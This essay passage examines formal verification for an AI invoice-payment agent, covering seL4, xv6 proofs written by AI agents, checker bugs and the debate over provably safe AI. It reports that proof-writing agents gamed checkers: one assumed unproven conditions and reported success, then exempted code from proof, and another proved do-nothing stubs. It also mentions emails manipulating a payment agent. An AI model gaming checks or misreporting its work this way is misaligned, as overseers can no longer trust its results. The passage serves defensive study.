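Verifying four independent parts would therefore take a quarter as much effort as verifying the whole. The post calls this argument vastly over-simplified, since real parts interact and somebody must also prove that they work together. The argument still supports moving the decision about a payment into a small program separate from the code that communicates with the bank. The figures in *SafeJIT* (2026), on a verified engine that compiles programs as they run, also support this. As the engine grew from 4,400 to 6,500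 lines of C, its proofs grew from 194,000 to 485,000 lines, and the optimisations added to the total fastest.

Stability matters because a change to the code can invalidate the proof. In a 1979 critique that Donaldson quotes, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis argued that a researcher might spend years verifying a program that stayed the same, but that real programs keep changing. When the seL4 team added a new kind of capability for replies, repairing the proofs took about a person-year.

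Exact specifications are hard to write, even for simple tasks. *Benchmarking Crimes* gives the example of a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the result have the same length as the input and be in increasing order, a function can satisfy it by ignoring the input's values and returning 0, 1, 2 and so on. Requiring every number in the result to come from the input still isn't enough, because the function could turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. The specification must also require each number to appear as often as it did in the input. Given how much care sorting needs, "pay only genuine invoices" can't realistically be specified exactly, but "never use the same approval twice" can.

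The last condition separates security from ordinary reliability. If a fault appears for only one value of a 64-bit number, a tester running a million random tests a second would need more than 500,000 years on average to find it. Customers are also very unlikely to trigger it by accident, so it hardly matters for most software. But an attacker who reads the code can work out the value and trigger the fault deliberately.

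AI has made that search much easier. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that one Anthropic model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects. Security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, but by 22 May the projects had adopted only 97 fixes. Anthropic expects such tools to favour defenders in the long term, though they may favour attackers in the short term.

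There is some direct evidence that proof removes faults of this kind. The seL4 Foundation cites a study in which researchers fuzzed C compilers, looking for cases where they silently produced wrong code. The researchers used about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler with a correctness proof. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which they could find no such errors.

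### The criteria applied to the invoice agent

| Component | Recommended effort | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel or sandbox | Machine-checked proof, preferably an existing one | Every other restriction depends on it, and a microkernel is small enough to prove |
| Policy evaluator | Machine-checked proof | It decides every call, it can be small, and its rules have an exact meaning |
| Policies | Automatic analysis, tests and review | They change often, and only the firm knows what it intended |
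| Type checker | Proof of the core rules by the language's developers, tests for the rest | Every program relies on the rules, but a whole compiler is large and keeps changing |
| Label propagation | Machine-checked proof | One lost label can let an email choose the payee, and Denning's rule gives an exact specification |
| Tool adapters | Types, tests and review | They are numerous and change whenever an outside service does |
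| Log data structure | Tests, and a second program that rechecks the log | An auditor can recompute every hash, so a bug will probably come to light |
| Log coverage | Automatic check for routes around the logger, then comparison with the bank's statement | It depends on every route to the bank, so correct logging code is not enough |
| Model | Tests, including simulated attacks | Nobody can state exactly what it should do with every email |

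The table shows where a proof has value, but it doesn't give the order in which a firm should do the work. A small firm whose agent runs on Linux with access to every bank function should begin by removing the functions it doesn't need and checking the payee against the order. In Alhindi's test, moving an agent to seL4 without removing any functions made no clear difference to the attacks. Moving to a verified kernel makes sense once the agent's permissions are narrow enough that breaking the kernel is the attacker's easiest route.

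The log data structure is a borderline case. It is small and has an exact specification, and a dishonest insider might well look for its faults. But an auditor can usually find a mistake in it afterwards by running a different program over the same entries and comparing the results. Proof is worth most where an error does its damage immediately, as in the policy evaluator, where a mistake may send money to a criminal before anybody looks.

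Tool adapters are the code that connects the agent to the mailbox, the bank and the accounts system. The payment function in this code must match each payment to an unused approval, and that check deserves more analysis than the adapters' row suggests. The check is short, the property to prove is exact, and an attacker gains directly from any fault in it. A designer can put the check in a separate program, prove that program correct, and use tests for the code that builds the bank's messages. The small parser that replaced Alhindi's email agent deserves the same treatment because strangers control everything it reads.

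A proof can show that label propagation combines labels correctly, but not that the initial labels are right. People have to review those, as they do the code regions that Sesame's analysis can't clear.

The model fails the third criterion, but some of the software that runs it does not. Donaldson and colleagues have started a project called Keystone to verify the programs that serve language models to many users at once. Those programs can be specified precisely, because a model computes its next word by applying a fixed mathematical function to its weights and the preceding text. A proof could rule out one customer's text leaking into another's reply, but it wouldn't guarantee that the reply is correct.

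### What proof cost before AI

seL4 is the usual yardstick. When its developers finished the first proof in 2009, the kernel had about 8,700 lines of C. *Benchmarking Crimes* corrects the figures that people often quote for the proof, which are 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. About 165,000 lines were written by hand, and the rest came from tools or belonged to general libraries. The proof of seL4 itself took 11 person-years, and the other nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. At 1,700 working hours a year, 11 person-years is about two hours of expert work for every line of code.

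CompCert needed somewhat less proof for its size, with about 6,000 lines for the compiler and 32,000 for the correctness proof, according to Donaldson. Such ratios poorly predict the effort another project will need, because a weak specification needs far less proof than a strong one for the same code.

According to *Benchmarking Crimes* in April 2025, nobody was likely to verify a system truly like seL4 at significantly lower cost soon. Nearly a year later, models still had difficulty with seL4's own proofs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were tested on a theorem that human experts had proved in three steps. Both models identified the theorem as part of seL4, but neither could apply one of the specialised proof commands correctly.

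### Kernels and cryptography proved by AI agents

Formal proof then quickly became easier. Donaldson dates the change to the leading models of late 2025, and used them to complete a sizeable proof in Lean without having used Lean before. Proof suits language models because a model can propose thousands of candidate steps and the checker rejects every one that doesn't follow, so wrong attempts do no harm.

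The clearest comparison with seL4 is in Kaashoek and Zeldovich's *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026). They used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. Their main theorem restricts what appears on the screen. If a user types `echo hello world`, for example, the system may print only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors.

| | seL4, first proof | xv6 |
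|---|---|---|
| Code | 8,700 lines of C | 6,657 lines of C and assembly |
| Proof, without generated files | 165,000 lines | 1.27 million lines |
| Human effort | 11 person-years | Two researchers over 102 days |
| Processor cores covered | One | Eight |
| Data leaks between programs | Covered by later proofs | Not covered |

Even if both researchers spent all 102 days on the project, the total would be less than seven person-months, about a twentieth of the effort for seL4. That total includes building the proof framework, which the 11 person-years for seL4 exclude. The comparison is rough because the two theorems cover different things, but no plausible adjustment would remove most of the difference.

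The Claude subscriptions cost less than $3,000, and renting several large virtual machines cost extra. A firm paying by the token (a word fragment) would probably pay much more, because the agents took in 174 billion tokens, though nearly all were repeats held in a cache.

Maintenance also became easier. The proof covers the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so any edit to the source code breaks it. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated the kernel 26 times. The typical proof repair took an agent 35 minutes and two human prompts, and the slowest they measured took 12.2 hours. This answers much of the 1979 objection that real programs change too often to verify.

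The work also found ten bugs in the kernel. One was a missing instruction to clear old code from the processor's cache before starting a new program, which could make the processor run code left over from an earlier one. The developers had tested xv6 only on an emulator that doesn't reproduce this behaviour, so further tests on it could not have revealed the bug.

The cost of verifying cryptographic software has fallen similarly. In *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026), an AI system proved a widely used library correct in 11.4 hours for $466.99, without changing its code. People had supplied the specification of each public function and a trusted library of mathematical facts. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write and verify security software in SPARK, a language designed for proof. For one encryption scheme, six hours of human supervision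 replaced about six weeks of work by a junior developer. Counting review and preparation, Philipp estimates an overall saving of 20 to 40 times, but the estimate rests on that single comparison. For most of the software, the proofs establish only that it won't crash or misuse memory, not that it is fully correct.

Formal verification may soon need fewer specialists. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that an ordinary coding agent wrote whole proofs better than systems built for the purpose. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes one person directing agents for five weeks to produce a chain of verified parts, from application code to a processor design. But expertise still matters for the hardest projects. Kaashoek and Zeldovich, who are operating-system researchers, wrote 160,000 words of prompts and designed many of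 the specifications and intermediate layers themselves.

### Where AI-written proofs go wrong

A checker can't verify that the specification is right. One of Philipp's agents wrote software for SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers. SSH derives its keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent swapped two of them. Every proof passed because nobody had specified the order. The software even completed the opening exchange with another SSH program, and the mistake appeared only when the first encrypted message came out wrong.

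Agents also take shortcuts to satisfy the checker. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After a new instruction forbade this, the agent began marking pieces of code as exempt from proof. *Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) examined an agent's memory-safety proofs for a hashing library and found that the 11 functions it had proved did almost nothing. Four were stubs that returned a fixed error code, and the other seven only passed calls on to other functions. The proofs also depended on an unproved lemma in the agent's toolchain.

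Mechanical rules catch many of these tricks. A proof assistant can list every assumption behind a theorem, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich run that check on their final theorem each time they build the proof. People must still read the theorem, but that is far less work than reading the proof. The main xv6 theorem depends on about 4,600 lines of definitions, plus a standard processor model of about 21,000 lines.

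Errors can also lie in software that the proof doesn't cover. According to Lean (2026), a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a common compression library, in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing the result and finding a buffer overflow, a serious memory error, in the runtime software that every compiled Lean program uses. The application code had no memory errors in 105 million runs, according to a passage from the post quoted by jmason.ie (2026). The proof held for the code it covered, but a firm running the program would still have been open to attack.

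Proof checkers can have bugs too. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) showed Lean accepting a short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) found errors in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, that let it confirm false statements. An honest author is unlikely to hit such a bug by chance, but an agent under pressure to finish might find one. Several teams have written independent checkers for Lean, so a firm can run an important proof through more than one, which helps unless the checkers share the same bug.

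Now that proofs take less work to write, the recommendations for the invoice agent change mainly for components that have an exact specification and where that work was the obstacle. A firm could now reasonably ask for proofs of the approval check, the email parser and even the log's data structure, and expect to keep them up to date as the code changes. The recommendations for the policies, log coverage and the model stay the same, because the work of writing a proof was never the obstacle there.

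### The dispute over provable safety

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further in *Provably safe systems*. They argue that proof should be the basis of AI safety in general, and that it is the only way to control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task. They reason that such a capable adversary will probably find any weakness, but that no intelligence can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. They therefore want powerful hardware to run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. AI would write the programs and proofs, and people would write the specifications with AI's help.

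People wouldn't need to trust the AI or understand its proofs, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark mentions a proof checker written in only 350 lines of Python.

Critics accept most of the case for formal proof in software but doubt that it extends beyond it. Tegmark and Omohundro's examples include machines that make DNA only when given a proof that it is safe, and drones that fly only with a proof of safety. Critics say that proving a DNA sequence can't harm anybody would require an exact model of the human body and of everything the sequence might interact with. Harm through persuasion is even harder to rule out, because whether a true statement misleads depends on the setting. A buyer would also have to establish that the physical machine is the one the proof describes.

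Omohundro replies that the critics have misread the proposal. A board of experts would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes no others. Engineers in every field already reason about simplified models of the world and build their designs to fit those models.

This is a good answer to the demand for a model of the human body, but it makes the list the weak point. Alhindi's accounts team had the same weakness, since an email could get an agent to change the bank's list of payees. A proof could also cover who may edit the list, but a person must still decide which sequences or suppliers belong on it, and that person can be wrong or deceived.

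Experience with xv6 supports both sides of the argument. Computer hardware is about the easiest part of the physical world to specify, since people designed it to follow written rules. Even so, when Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran 77 tests to compare their model of the machine with an emulator and two other implementations, they found 35 discrepancies. For instance, their model of the disk handled requests strictly in order, while the emulated disk could reorder them. Until they corrected this, their proof assumed an ordering that the kernel's disk didn't guarantee. They then fixed the model and repaired the proofs, which is how Tegmark and Omohundro would expect the work to go. A model of a society couldn't be tested and corrected so easily.

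The critics' other objection is that formal code can be as sloppy as any other. An AI trying to produce a proof may weaken the theorem, add a convenient assumption or exploit a bug in the checker, and the result will still look rigorous. The stub functions and silenced conditions described above are examples. Supporters can answer that these are fixable faults in particular tools. The system that verified the cryptographic library for $466.99 used mechanical checks wherever possible to block known routes to false success, instead of relying on instructions to the model. Such checks work well against invented assumptions and unproved lemmas, but they do little to catch a correctly proved theorem that doesn't express the property the developers need.

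The two sides partly agree. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect anybody to verify a large language model directly, because its inner workings are too messy, so they hope to extract what a model has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. In his talk, Tegmark describes a small network that learned to add binary numbers. A program extracted the method as Python code, and the researchers then proved that the code adds all numbers correctly. However, addition has an exact specification, unlike deciding whether an invoice looks suspicious. Many of the critics work on formal methods themselves and want more verified infrastructure as one layer of defence among several.

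The two sides still disagree about whether proof is the only route to safety. For kernels, cryptography and policy evaluators, the events of 2026 favour Tegmark and Omohundro. AI now finds flaws in unproved software faster than people can fix them, and it has made proofs easy enough to produce that they are a practical response. The evidence that proof is the only route is much weaker. The attacks that got past LeanGuard worked through what the agent told the user. To rule them out by proof, somebody would first have to specify exactly which sentences a user should not believe.
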